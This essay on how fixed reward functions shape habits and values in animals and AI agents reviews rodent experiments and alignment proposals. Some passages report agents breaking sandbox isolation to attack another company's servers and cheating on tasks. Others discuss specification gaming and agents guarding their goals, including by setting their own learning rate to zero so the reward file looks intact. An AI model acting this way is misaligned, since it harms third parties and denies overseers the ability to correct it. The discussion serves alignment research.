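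In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) examined the simpler change from being very thirsty to not being thirsty. They used 32 rats, eight in each of four groups. For six days the rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. Half tried a flavoured drink on their thirsty days and half on the other days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the final test, half had as much water as they wanted. During the half-hour test, pressing the lever produced nothing.

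| State when first trying the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that had tried the drink only when thirsty kept working for it when they didn't need it. The bottom group, which had tried it when not thirsty, pressed reliably less than the other three. The groups were small, and the 107% figure did not differ reliably from the thirsty rats' results.

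When the lever produced the drink again in a later session, the two groups that weren't thirsty pressed at 71% and 77% of their training level, compared with 85% and 96% for the thirsty groups. The drink had therefore become less rewarding to the rats that weren't thirsty, as expected from an inborn rule that ties its reward to thirst. But in the earlier test, these rats' preference for the drink had fallen only if they had already learned what it was like to drink it without being thirsty.

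Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the rats' knowledge of what the lever produced mattered. They trained 36 more rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. Since both drinks came in the same box, a general association between the box and drinking could not explain the difference.

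Rats don't always need to taste a reward while hungry before hunger changes their preference for it. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned one action for sugar water and another for salt water. When they later became hungry, they immediately favoured the sugar action. They may already have linked sweetness closely with food, either innately or through earlier experience.

### How both results can be true

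The salt-deficient rats adjusted before they had tasted anything, and the rats in the thirst experiments usually didn't. But the tasks differed, since the salt-deficient rats gained nothing by nibbling the lever, whereas the others had to use what they knew about an action and its outcome.

Byrnes explains the results with two routes by which a bodily need can affect behaviour. On the shorter route, a Thought Assessor predicts something specific, such as salt in the mouth. The steering subsystem combines this prediction with the state of the body and responds positively if the rat needs salt. This rule is inborn, so the rat does not have to learn the value of salt. The other route runs through the critic, which can take thirst into account only if it has learned to do so from earlier experience.

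The specific forecasts may not reach far ahead. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the water arrived just as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiments, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a tray and open a flap before it could drink. Byrnes suggests that the forecast of drinking was therefore very weak while the rat was at the lever, and that only the critic made pressing attractive.

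Bernard Balleine, Dickinson's colleague, found evidence for this in a single experiment. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to look for the food. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when they became hungry, though they opened the flap often. In a 1995 experiment on the same question, tasting the food in the new state had a larger effect on the action further from the food.

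Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He began to feel sick only when he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he tasted it. Byrnes interprets this as the critic still assigning the trip a high value, while a specific forecast of nausea arose only at close range. In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was an oversimplification. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the thought of it, so some bodily forecasts in people must arise even when the food is not nearby.

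Salt deficiency can make rats work harder even when the work hasn't led to salt. Dickinson and a colleague put rats in a box with salt water behind one door, plain water behind another, and a lever that opened one of the doors. When the rats later became salt-deficient, they pressed the lever more, and they pressed it equally often whether it had led to salt water or plain water. Byrnes suggests that the box as a whole made them expect salt and excited them, and that the lever gave them something to do.

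Drugs also separate the two effects. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors and stopped a cue for reward from boosting their approach and lever-pressing. Dayan and Berridge, who review this and earlier work, report that incentive learning proceeds normally under such drugs.

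In 2005, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the lag. The rats' planning system may correctly estimate that a drink is worth less to an animal that isn't thirsty, but this estimate may be uncertain because the situation is new. If the brain relies on whichever system is more certain, the habit system could control behavior until the rat tastes the drink.

Neither explanation requires a fault in the reward function. The function can produce the right reward for a drink while an animal's plans still rely on an outdated value. According to Byrnes, this is most likely when the reward is several steps away. An artificial agent could avoid some of the problem if its planner applied the reward function directly to imagined outcomes, as LeCun's design does with intrinsic cost. The agent would also have to predict its future needs correctly. Otherwise, a robot with a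 full battery would not plan for needing a charger later that night.

### Outcome devaluation and overtraining

A habit should persist even when the animal knows it no longer wants the outcome. The standard test for this is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson used in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without working for it. The experimenters then put the rats off one of the two foods by letting them eat it and giving them a drug that made them ill. In a test without food, the rats pressed less if the illness had followed the pellets they used to work for. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed, meaning it depended on what they expected to get and how much they wanted it.

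In 1982 Adams reported that more training could remove this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. This became the classic example of overtraining, in which enough repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. A human example would be the woman who walks to the café at noon though she isn't hungry.

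Persistence doesn't always indicate a habit. In some later experiments, rats that had become ill after drinking sugar water kept working for it unless they had tasted it again. The rats that kept working may have been pursuing the sugar water as a goal because they hadn't yet learned its new value.

Extra training also gives a rat more experience of eating the food while hungry. In one set of experiments, this experience, rather than the extra lever-pressing, made rats slow to adjust when they were full. They did adjust if they had more chances to eat the food while full. So at least some of what looks like habit after long training may be a well-established preference.

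Byrnes uses value to explain habits that remain after these possibilities are ruled out. Value spreads back from the outcome to the action, as in his smartphone story, until the action is attractive by itself. On this account, reward produced the habit, and further experience of reward can correct it, though perhaps slowly.

Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. Long training may make an animal's idea of the outcome less specific, so that a rat expects "tasty food" where it once expected a particular pellet. Making that pellet unattractive would then have little effect on the rat's behavior, even though the rat was still acting to get tasty food.

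They propose a way to tell this apart from a stored value with no content. Suppose a woman in London smells food from a stall and gets hungry, but can't tell what the food is. She then reads that London's street food is unhygienic. If she has even a vague idea that the smell means street food, the news can make the smell less appealing, whereas a bare value attached to the smell would not change.

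### Habits from repetition alone

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig removed value from the explanation altogether. In a theory published in 2019, they proposed that an animal strengthens a habit simply by repeating an action in the same situation. A simple version of the rule is:

h ← h + α(a − h)

Here h is the strength of the habit, a is 1 if the animal performs the action and 0 if it does something else, and α is the learning rate, as before. Neither r nor V appears in the rule. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its habit predicted it.

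Suppose the woman starts with no habit of going to the café, and α is 0.1. After 20 lunches there, h is 0.88. If the soup then becomes terrible but she keeps going because a friend likes the place, her habit continues to grow, because the quality of the soup affects h only if it changes where she eats. If she instead eats elsewhere for the next ten days, h falls from 0.88 to 0.31.

Lasting memories of objects' values in the monkey brain are some evidence for a system that is slow to respond to reward. In 2013 Hyoung Kim and Okihide Hikosaka compared two regions of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Neurons in the head of the caudate tracked the values of objects when those values kept changing, while neurons in the tail responded to values that had stayed the same through long training. Temporarily switching off the head disrupted the monkeys' ability to tell good objects from bad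 ones when values were changing, and switching off the tail disrupted it when values were stable. Memories in the tail can last more than 100 days without further reward.

Those memories still distinguish objects that used to bring large rewards from objects that didn't, so their persistence doesn't show that the brain formed them without value. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) tested for value-free learning more directly in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and earned a reward for choosing the correct port, left or right, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. The experimenters measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, which corresponds to the tail of the caudate in monkeys.

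Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as the mice learned which movement followed which sound, and it grew again when unfamiliar white noise replaced a familiar sound. It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. This is what one would expect if the signal depended on how surprising an action is, regardless of how good it is.

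Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum when mice chose a particular side. Over a session the mice became more likely to choose that side, though the stimulation didn't affect their choice on the trial when they received it. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no such effect. Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail. Dopamine there could apparently reinforce an action without making anything feel good or bad.

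The tail also mattered more as training went on. Silencing its output neurons did not significantly affect the mice's choices early in training, but it consistently did once they were more than 65% accurate. Eleven mice without a working tail learned more slowly than ten control mice and never became as accurate.

A simulation suggests why reward is still necessary. An agent that only repeated its past actions never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept doing so. An agent with a value-based system learned the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. In the combined agent, reward determined which action became common, and repetition then turned that action into a habit. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore describe these habits as a store of what was valuable over the long term.

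These experiments don't yet show that habits in general work this way. They used one kind of task, and dopamine in the same part of the striatum also responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw both kinds of response in the same mice and suspect that separate groups of neurons produce them. But other findings also suggest that dopamine drives learning about more than value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting one neutral cue from another, before either cue was linked to food.

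If habits do form through repetition, a frozen reward function doesn't directly control them. It can weaken a bad habit only by making the value-based system choose something else often enough. Freezing the critic wouldn't stop the habit from growing either, because the habit-learning rule doesn't use the critic's estimates. A designer who wanted to freeze habits would have to find that rule's separate learning rate and set it to zero.

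### The search for habits in people

People do things out of habit, but psychologists have had trouble producing habits in the laboratory by overtraining. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. They gave people extensive practice in versions of several established tasks, some for earning rewards and others for avoiding something unpleasant, and then devalued the outcomes. Extra practice did not make people more likely to keep responding. Two of the five attempts repeated an earlier experiment that had apparently succeeded.

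In contingency degradation, another test for habits, the experimenter changes the rules so that responding prevents the reward. A person acting out of habit should keep responding anyway. But this test also fails to reveal habits in people, according to the title of a 2025 paper by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

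Some apparent successes may be errors in the other direction. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome enough. Someone who eats a bowl of crisps and then keeps pressing a button for more may still want a few, so her persistence could be goal-directed.

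An experiment with time pressure gives a clearer result. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed which keys were correct for some of the symbols. People who had practised for several days often pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly, but pressed the new one when they had a little more time. They had formed a habit, but their slower, goal-directed system could override it before they moved.

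This may explain many of the failures. A volunteer who has just learned that an outcome is worthless, and who has time to think, can easily stop herself from responding. Experiments that devalue outcomes would then underestimate how many habits people have. But Hardwick's result concerns how people learn and suppress responses. It doesn't show whether repetition alone created those responses, because people were also rewarded by succeeding during practice. The evidence for learning without value is still much stronger in mice.

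### Habits in an agent that plans well

A good planner could override most bad habits, as Hardwick's volunteers did when they had enough time. Overriding a habit would also weaken it, because under the repetition rule a habit weakens whenever the agent does something else. If planning took no time or computation, an agent would have little reason to use habits.

Planning takes time and computing power, however, so developers would probably let an agent handle routine decisions without it. Suppose a household robot has helped an elderly man out of his chair by the left arm every morning for a year. One day he injures that arm. The robot's world model records the injury, and its planner would choose a different grip if it ran. But if the robot treats the task as routine, it may reach for the injured arm before it has made a plan. Even a reward function that strongly penalises causing pain might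 not affect that first movement.

Daw and colleagues proposed that control goes to whichever system is more certain, habit or planning. After a year of practice, the habit system may be very certain about what to do, while an unfamiliar change makes the planning system less certain. The habit system could then take control when the agent most needs to plan. A designer could prevent this by having surprising events trigger planning, provided the agent recognised them as surprising.

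Habits can also affect planning. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible continuations before it chooses a move, and a network suggests which moves to examine. Training adjusts those suggestions towards the moves that the search favoured. This correction has much the same form as a − h in the repetition rule and contains no reward. The results of games influence the suggestions mainly through the critic, which guides the search.

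This makes AlphaZero's search much more efficient, but it can also make the program miss good moves. If the network gives a move almost no weight, the search may never examine it, and then neither the critic nor the reward function can make the program more likely to choose it. During training, AlphaZero's developers added random noise to the network's suggestions so that the search would sometimes examine neglected moves. A research agent would need something similar, or after a year of running one kind of experiment it might stop considering any other kind.

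Developers could sometimes fix a bad habit more easily than a bad preference. If they erased the habit and the agent's preferences were sound, its planner could work out what to do and gradually build a new habit, though the agent would be slower for a while. If the preferences had drifted, the planner would rebuild the same bad habit.

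## How firmly a fixed reward function holds learned values

Preferences and habits can lag behind changes in reward, but hunger is hard to ignore for long. Even a monk who has studied philosophy for forty years still gets hungry. This persistence is the best argument for freezing the innate reward function, because it suggests that a few inborn drives can keep influencing a mind that has learned an enormous amount.

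In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this. He starts with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they broke out and began to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, which lasted several days and which nobody had asked for. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but dropped its objection when another agent urged it to keep going. A few withdrew, and almost none tried to alert a human.

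Zador says that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Caring is then a matter of degree. One agent's objection seems to have had some effect until another agent pushed back. Hunger is more robust, because argument does not stop a starving person from wanting food.

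Developers train language models mostly on text, then add a final round of training that rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. The Transmitter calls the result a veneer that people can easily strip away. An innate reward function, by contrast, produces reward at every meal for as long as the animal lives, so it can keep correcting values long after they first form.

The incident illustrates the problem better than it supports the remedy, because the agents had nothing like an animal's drives. Durable wants are also not necessarily good. A hungry man may know that theft is wrong and still act on his hunger by stealing a loaf.

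Adam Marblestone makes a similar case in his essay for Asterisk, arguing that Thought Assessors, and the inborn rules that use their forecasts, keep people's motives in line with their instincts as those motives grow more sophisticated. Evolution could not simply have rewarded survival and reproduction, he writes, because those results come too late to teach a young animal anything. It instead provided intermediate rewards, including some for play and exploration, whose benefits come only later in life. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone compared these inherited rewards to a lot of Python code that turns on different training signals for different brain areas at different stages of development.

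Zador's set of wants is therefore small only compared with everything an animal learns. A designer who copied it might need a long program with a timetable. Marblestone also warns that even a full understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. He suggests that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may be failures of the brain's internal teaching, in which case it sometimes fails even in people.

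### Copying human social drives

Hunger would make an agent seek food or electricity, but it wouldn't make the agent kind. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador looks to social animals for drives that might. These animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and people have harnessed those instincts by domesticating some species. He offers this as inspiration for AI alignment but doesn't specify a design.

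Byrnes's plan is more definite. He wants to work out how human social instincts operate and put them, or something inspired by them, into an agent's reward function. His main argument is that people have these instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so a plan like this could work in principle. He adds that if humans can build a society that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like agents presumably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever developers do.

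*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to reproduce those drives in source code and which motives developers should want. The motives must be possible to code, ethically acceptable, and helpful to the world in withstanding misaligned superintelligence. One motive that may be worth reproducing is the desire to find out the truth and share it.

As of late 2025, his biggest worry about the plan was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among humans and faces some balance of power. These conditions may have to last as long as the agent runs, and he doubts that developers could arrange anything similar for an artificial agent.

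A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives reasons to share that worry. People depend on one another for food and other necessities, and the police catch many of those who cause harm. The commenter guesses that at least 1–5% of people would commit worse and worse acts for personal gain if they knew nobody would ever find out. Byrnes agrees with the general point. He uses human kindness only as proof that kindness is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

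A developer could therefore freeze human social drives perfectly and still lose their good effects. A person who enjoys approval tends to be considerate when his neighbours can shun him. The same drive might not make an agent considerate if it thinks a thousand times faster than the people around it and needs nothing from them.

### The strength of the correction

A fixed reward function corrects learned values through the prediction error, so how firmly it holds them depends on how much the agent learns from each experience. A short calculation shows how much error remains when the correct value keeps changing.

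Suppose the café's soup is slowly getting worse, so that the correct value of going there falls by d between one visit and the next. Let e be the gap between the woman's estimate and the correct value just before an update. The update closes a fraction α of the gap and leaves (1 − α)e, and then the correct value falls by another d. The gap stops growing when the two effects balance:

(1 − α)e + d = e

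which gives

e = d/α

If d is 0.001 and α is 0.01, her estimate settles 0.1 above the correct value and stays there as long as the soup keeps getting worse. The same formula applies if the soup stays the same and something else pushes her estimate up. If the café's advertisements added 0.001 to the estimate between visits, it would also settle 0.1 too high, because the correction limits the effect of a steady push but never removes it.

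A higher learning rate α reduces this lag but makes the critic's estimate noisier. If the reward from lunch varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the random error in the estimate has a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)).

| Learning rate α | Steady lag if d = 0.001 | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

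Raising the learning rate α from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the lag to a tenth but more than triples the random error. No learning rate makes both the lag and the error negligible. A designer could reduce the problem by using a high rate only when conditions seem to be changing.

The formula measures time in visits, so correction is much weaker in rare situations. If the correct value falls by 0.001 a day and the woman goes to the café every 30 days, d is 0.03. With α at 0.01, the lag is 3. If she never goes, the lag grows by 0.001 a day without limit.

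Real rewards cannot directly correct the critic's estimate for a situation that the agent never enters. The critic may generalise from similar situations, or the agent may imagine what would happen, but the correction can be wrong if the situations differ in important ways or the agent imagines the outcome inaccurately. This matters most for rare, high-stakes choices. For example, an agent that has never had the chance to seize control of a power station has never received a reward or penalty for doing so, even if its critic has been trained on thousands of ordinary tasks.

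### Learning that continues and learning that gets stuck

In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how reinforcement learning (RL) shapes an animal's values over its life. In "RL with continuous learning", experience keeps updating the values, so they reflect the animal's reward function and its current surroundings. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck", the animal learns values early in life and later experience doesn't change them.

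Byrnes thinks that learned values usually keep changing with experience and get stuck only in exceptional cases. A mouse that often smells cheese before eating it learns to like the smell. If the smell later stops leading to cheese, the mouse generally stops liking it quite quickly, so its early experience makes little lasting difference.

The value equation supports him up to a point. If an agent follows the same policy and keeps visiting every situation, its critic will approach the same estimates whatever they were at first. But an agent's values affect which situations it visits. Suppose two cafés serve lunches worth 6 and 8, and a woman estimates the better one at 2 because of a bad meal there when she was ten. If she always picks the café with the higher estimate, she'll never go back and correct her mistake. Her sister, who has the same reward function but missed that meal, prefers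 the better café all her life.

Engineers commonly make reinforcement learning agents sometimes try options that seem worse, which would correct the woman's mistake. But developers would not want a powerful agent to try everything, and some of its values could go uncorrected because they kept it from experimenting.

Byrnes's evidence for continuous learning in people comes from identical twins. He says they have remarkably similar personalities, and that twins raised by different families in different towns are about as similar as twins raised together. He concludes that neither parents nor anyone else in a child's environment can permanently shape the child's personality and values to any measurable extent.

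The twin comparison can't support such a broad conclusion. Byrnes limits it to twins raised in the same country, so it can't detect the influence of anything their families have in common, which usually includes language, laws and much of their schooling. He accepts this, saying that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived entirely among the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals. In the value equation, the twins would have had the same r but a very different P.

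People with similar personalities can have different values. Two equally stubborn and sociable twins could campaign for opposing parties. Identical genes also produce similar faces, bodies and learning algorithms, so even a strong resemblance between twins wouldn't show that the reward function was responsible.

Developers could test this more cleanly on artificial agents by making several copies of one agent, all with the same frozen reward function, and giving them different early training before moving them to the same environment. If the copies' values then converged, that would be evidence of continuous learning, while lasting differences would show that the order of training mattered.

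### Learning the reward function's mistakes

Strong correction is useful only to the extent that the reward function is right. Suppose the household robot gets a reward of 1 for every minute its camera detects the elderly man smiling. Making him tea earns about 5 an hour. The robot then finds that taping a photograph of him smiling in front of the camera earns 60 an hour.

If we ignore later rewards and set α to 0.1, ten hours with the photograph raise the robot's estimate for such an hour from 0 to about 39, while the estimate for tea stays at 5. The update rule has worked correctly, and it would have corrected a mistakenly high estimate for tea in the same way. A higher learning rate would only have made the robot abandon the man sooner.

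In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this pressure to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". Designers can try to hold it back, but he expects the learning algorithm to find ways around their efforts that they haven't thought of. For example, if a reward function counted people's signals of happiness and distress, an agent could score well by forcing people to signal happiness or by altering the people.

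He sees one advantage in a close fit between an agent's desires and its reward function. Researchers can examine the function in advance and ask which strategies it would reward. They won't anticipate every tactic, just as they can't predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but they have something definite to analyse. If an agent's desires stop changing early, they may depend on the order of its experiences, its learning algorithm's biases and perhaps even the random numbers used to initialise it.

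Byrnes relates these two possibilities to the well-known failures of specification gaming, where an agent's motives go wrong because developers keep updating its desires and make them worse, and goal misgeneralisation, where the motives go wrong because developers fail to update the desires. Goal misgeneralisation is usually defined more narrowly, as an agent keeping its skills in a new situation but using them to pursue the wrong goal.

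OpenAI documented a simple case of specification gaming in 2016. It trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

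The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as reaching the coin throughout training. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

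Neither agent was brain-like, and the second case is weaker evidence about an agent that never stops learning. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent after training had ended. An agent that was still learning would have received no reward at the right-hand end and would have lowered its estimate of the value of going there. Continued correction should therefore reduce goal misgeneralisation, at least where the agent's mistakes reduce its reward. Further training with the same reward would not have changed the boat's behaviour, however long it continued.

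*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources in the summer of 2026. Some of this looks like specification gaming, since cheating can earn credit for work that an agent hasn't done. But describing the behaviour doesn't establish which training rewards, if any, taught it. The boat race is a much smaller and older example, but its reward and the resulting behaviour are both easy to inspect.

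### Avoiding the first cigarette

An agent that understands how experience changes it can choose which experiences to have. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he smoked, his reward function would probably respond to nicotine, and his critic would then learn to value smoking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration".

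Whether an agent would avoid the cigarette depends on how it plans. Suppose smoking would bring a reward of 5 a day once the agent was addicted, but its present critic assigns a value of −3 to the thought of being an addict. The agent refuses if it consults its present critic, but smokes if it applies the reward function directly to the future it imagines. Applying the reward function directly would help a robot with a full battery plan for when it is flat, but would also make a predicted addiction attractive. An agent that relies on its present critic is more likely to protect its values, whether they are good or bad.

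This can be good or bad for developers. A robot that cares about the elderly man might stay away from the photograph because it foresees how the reward would change its values. A robot that has come to enjoy deceiving people might avoid any situation in which a penalty would remove that enjoyment. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls a similar behaviour "exploration hacking", though Byrnes thinks the name wrongly suggests that the behaviour is always harmful.

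Byrnes expects agents to resist changes to their desires by default. He imagines a man leading a long nuclear disarmament project and making steady progress. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug, or a meditation workshop, that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because, once content, he would abandon the project. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to preserve their goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

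Byrnes considers an agent's default tendency to protect its current goals strong but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want and think they have grown wiser. He admits that a cynic might call this a rationalisation by people who have no choice. A commenter on the essay doubts that we can learn much about more capable agents from humans, because most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, whereas a superhuman agent might. The commenter adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tried to design a motivation system without the incentive to protect goals and failed.

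An artificial agent would also have more direct methods, none of which requires changing the reward function. It could change its own learning rates, build a successor with different rules for updating desires, or give itself a way to inspect updates and undo them before they took effect. If it set α to zero, the developers could check the reward file and find it intact even though the agent no longer learned anything from rewards. For the reward function to keep shaping the agent's values, the developers would also have to protect the learning rule and prevent the agent from running an altered copy of itself elsewhere.

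### Turning down hunger

People can't adjust their own learning rates, but they can weaken hunger, an inborn drive, with the drug semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy). Semaglutide mimics a gut hormone that helps people feel full after a meal. It acts partly on receptors in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain much of the innate reward function. People who take it to lose weight usually feel less hungry and eat less.

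The reasons for taking it are at least partly learned. A man may start because his doctor has explained what diabetes does to the kidneys, or because he wants to keep up with his grandchildren. Genes don't encode the concept of diabetes. His learned world model includes a danger he has never experienced and a treatment that chemists only recently invented, and this knowledge leads him to weaken one of his oldest drives.

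This is awkward for Zador's claim, at least if the claim applies to each want separately. Hunger kept its influence over people partly because nobody could change it directly. Dieters could decide to eat less, but they had to make that decision again at every meal, and many eventually gave in. Once researchers understood the hunger circuit well enough to influence it, a person could act on a single decision to eat less and then find later meals easier to resist.

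The evidence from people who stop taking the drug is more favourable to Zador. In STEP 1, a trial of nearly 2,000 adults published in 2021, those who took semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight over 68 weeks, compared with about 2% for those who took a placebo. Researchers followed some participants for a year after the drug and the accompanying lifestyle coaching ended, and those who had taken semaglutide regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. The drug seems to have changed a signal to the drive without changing the underlying rule.

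Zador could also reply that other inborn drives, such as fear of illness or a desire for approval, led to the decision to take the drug. Inborn drives as a group would then have stayed in control, even though one of them was overridden. This is plausible, but it makes the claim much weaker. If any inborn drive may override any other, we can't predict from the claim which one will prevail. A designer usually needs a particular drive to last, and the weaker claim allows for an agent that switches off its compassion to serve its curiosity.

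If an artificial agent could edit the code for one of its drives, the change would last until someone reversed it, whereas an appetite suppressed by medicine can return when the treatment stops. Animals' wants last partly because brains are hard to operate on. In software, developers would have to deliberately protect drives from being edited.

### Where mature values come from

Even if nobody tampers with the reward function, how much it controls an adult agent's values depends on how those values develop from it. Beren Millidge, first author of *Reward Bases*, disputes Byrnes's account in the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He is the commenter who used the history of slavery to argue that people learn much of their morality from culture through their world models.

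Millidge's main example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should produce as much well-being as possible, counting everyone's equally. He thinks some people now feel its conclusions viscerally because they have lived with the ideas for long enough. Culture also reflects that cooperation can benefit purely selfish people. Millidge thinks this learned, verbal morality is better than the standard human instincts. He would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, than by a randomly chosen human. He still considers it important to understand how inborn rewards and the world model combine to make people care about distant strangers.

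Byrnes agrees that culture matters but disagrees about how people absorb it. Language models absorb culture by learning to predict text, but he argues that people absorb it because their innate drives make them want to, and that they are especially ready to copy the habits and preferences of those they regard as high-status. He also argues that every social movement draws on something people find innately motivating, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or a sense of justice.

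The example of the leaves is a good argument that innate drives limit which values can catch on, but it doesn't help explain which of the remaining values a person will adopt. Byrnes points out that compassion for foreigners and hatred of them both draw on real human drives, and he concedes that how people end up with the values they do is complicated and perhaps underdetermined.

For a designer, the two men therefore disagree less than it first appears. Under either account, two agents with the same frozen drives can reach opposite moral conclusions. Byrnes's account also explains how this could happen. If an agent has a fixed drive to win the approval of those it admires, that drive can change its values whenever the agent starts to admire someone else.

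The experiment in which rats heard two sounds before learning about food helps a little in deciding between the accounts. The rats learned that one sound predicted the other, but they would work for the earlier sound only if the later one already had value when the two were paired. If human morality works similarly, a fact or an argument has to connect with something a person already cares about, which fits Byrnes's account. But a long chain of reasoning might lead the person to value something far removed from that starting point, which fits Millidge's. The experiment is also a very remote model of a moral change such as becoming a utilitarian, since the rats were pressing a lever for a two-second sound.

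In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, reward strengthens whatever in the brain led to it. When a toddler drinks some juice and enjoys it, for example, the tendency to reach for juice when it is in view gets stronger. Over time many such tendencies form and combine. Pope and Turner call them shards, meaning influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. The child ends up wanting juice, friends and bedtime stories, and needn't care about reward itself.

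On this theory, a frozen reward function would have most of its influence while the shards were forming. Once mature, the agent might protect its shards from further change. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines an AI that becomes reflective enough to manage its own value drift. If its early training had gone well, this would help, because the agent would protect its values from a flawed reward function.

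Another commenter on Byrnes's essay gives a reason to doubt that shards would protect themselves. Suppose a man's quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. His dislike of the smell makes him reluctant to walk there, but it gives him no reason to reject a plan to wear a mask, because only the smell itself triggers the dislike. Similarly, an agent that finds it unpleasant to notice that it is misleading someone might avoid the unpleasantness by not noticing. The commenter expects agents to work around such context-bound preferences in pursuit of their long-term goals, and to do so more effectively as they become more intelligent.

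Shard theory and Byrnes's continuous learning differ most in what they suggest about an agent that can predict that its values will be corrected. A mouse doesn't know that it will stop liking the smell of cheese if the cheese stops arriving, so it keeps sniffing and the liking fades. An agent that loved its work, and knew that a year of unrewarded effort would end that love, could find other work first to keep that from happening.

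## Freezing the critic while concepts keep changing

An agent that foresees a correction to its values may try to avoid it. A designer who distrusts the reward function could prevent such corrections by giving the agent good values and then switching off the algorithm that updates them. The agent would keep learning about the world, and flaws in the reward function could no longer shift its values towards specification gaming. But those values would be attached to concepts in the agent's world model, and the concepts would keep changing.

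### Three proposals for installing a value

Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and called it a plan for "mediocre alignment". As he summarises it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, developers would take roughly these steps:

1. Let the agent learn until its world model contains a concept such as human flourishing.
2. Use interpretability, meaning methods for working out what a network represents, to find the activity that stands for that concept.
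3. Edit the critic so that it gives the concept a very high value.
4. Turn off the desire-updating algorithm, or limit it so that this value never fades and no other value becomes comparably strong.

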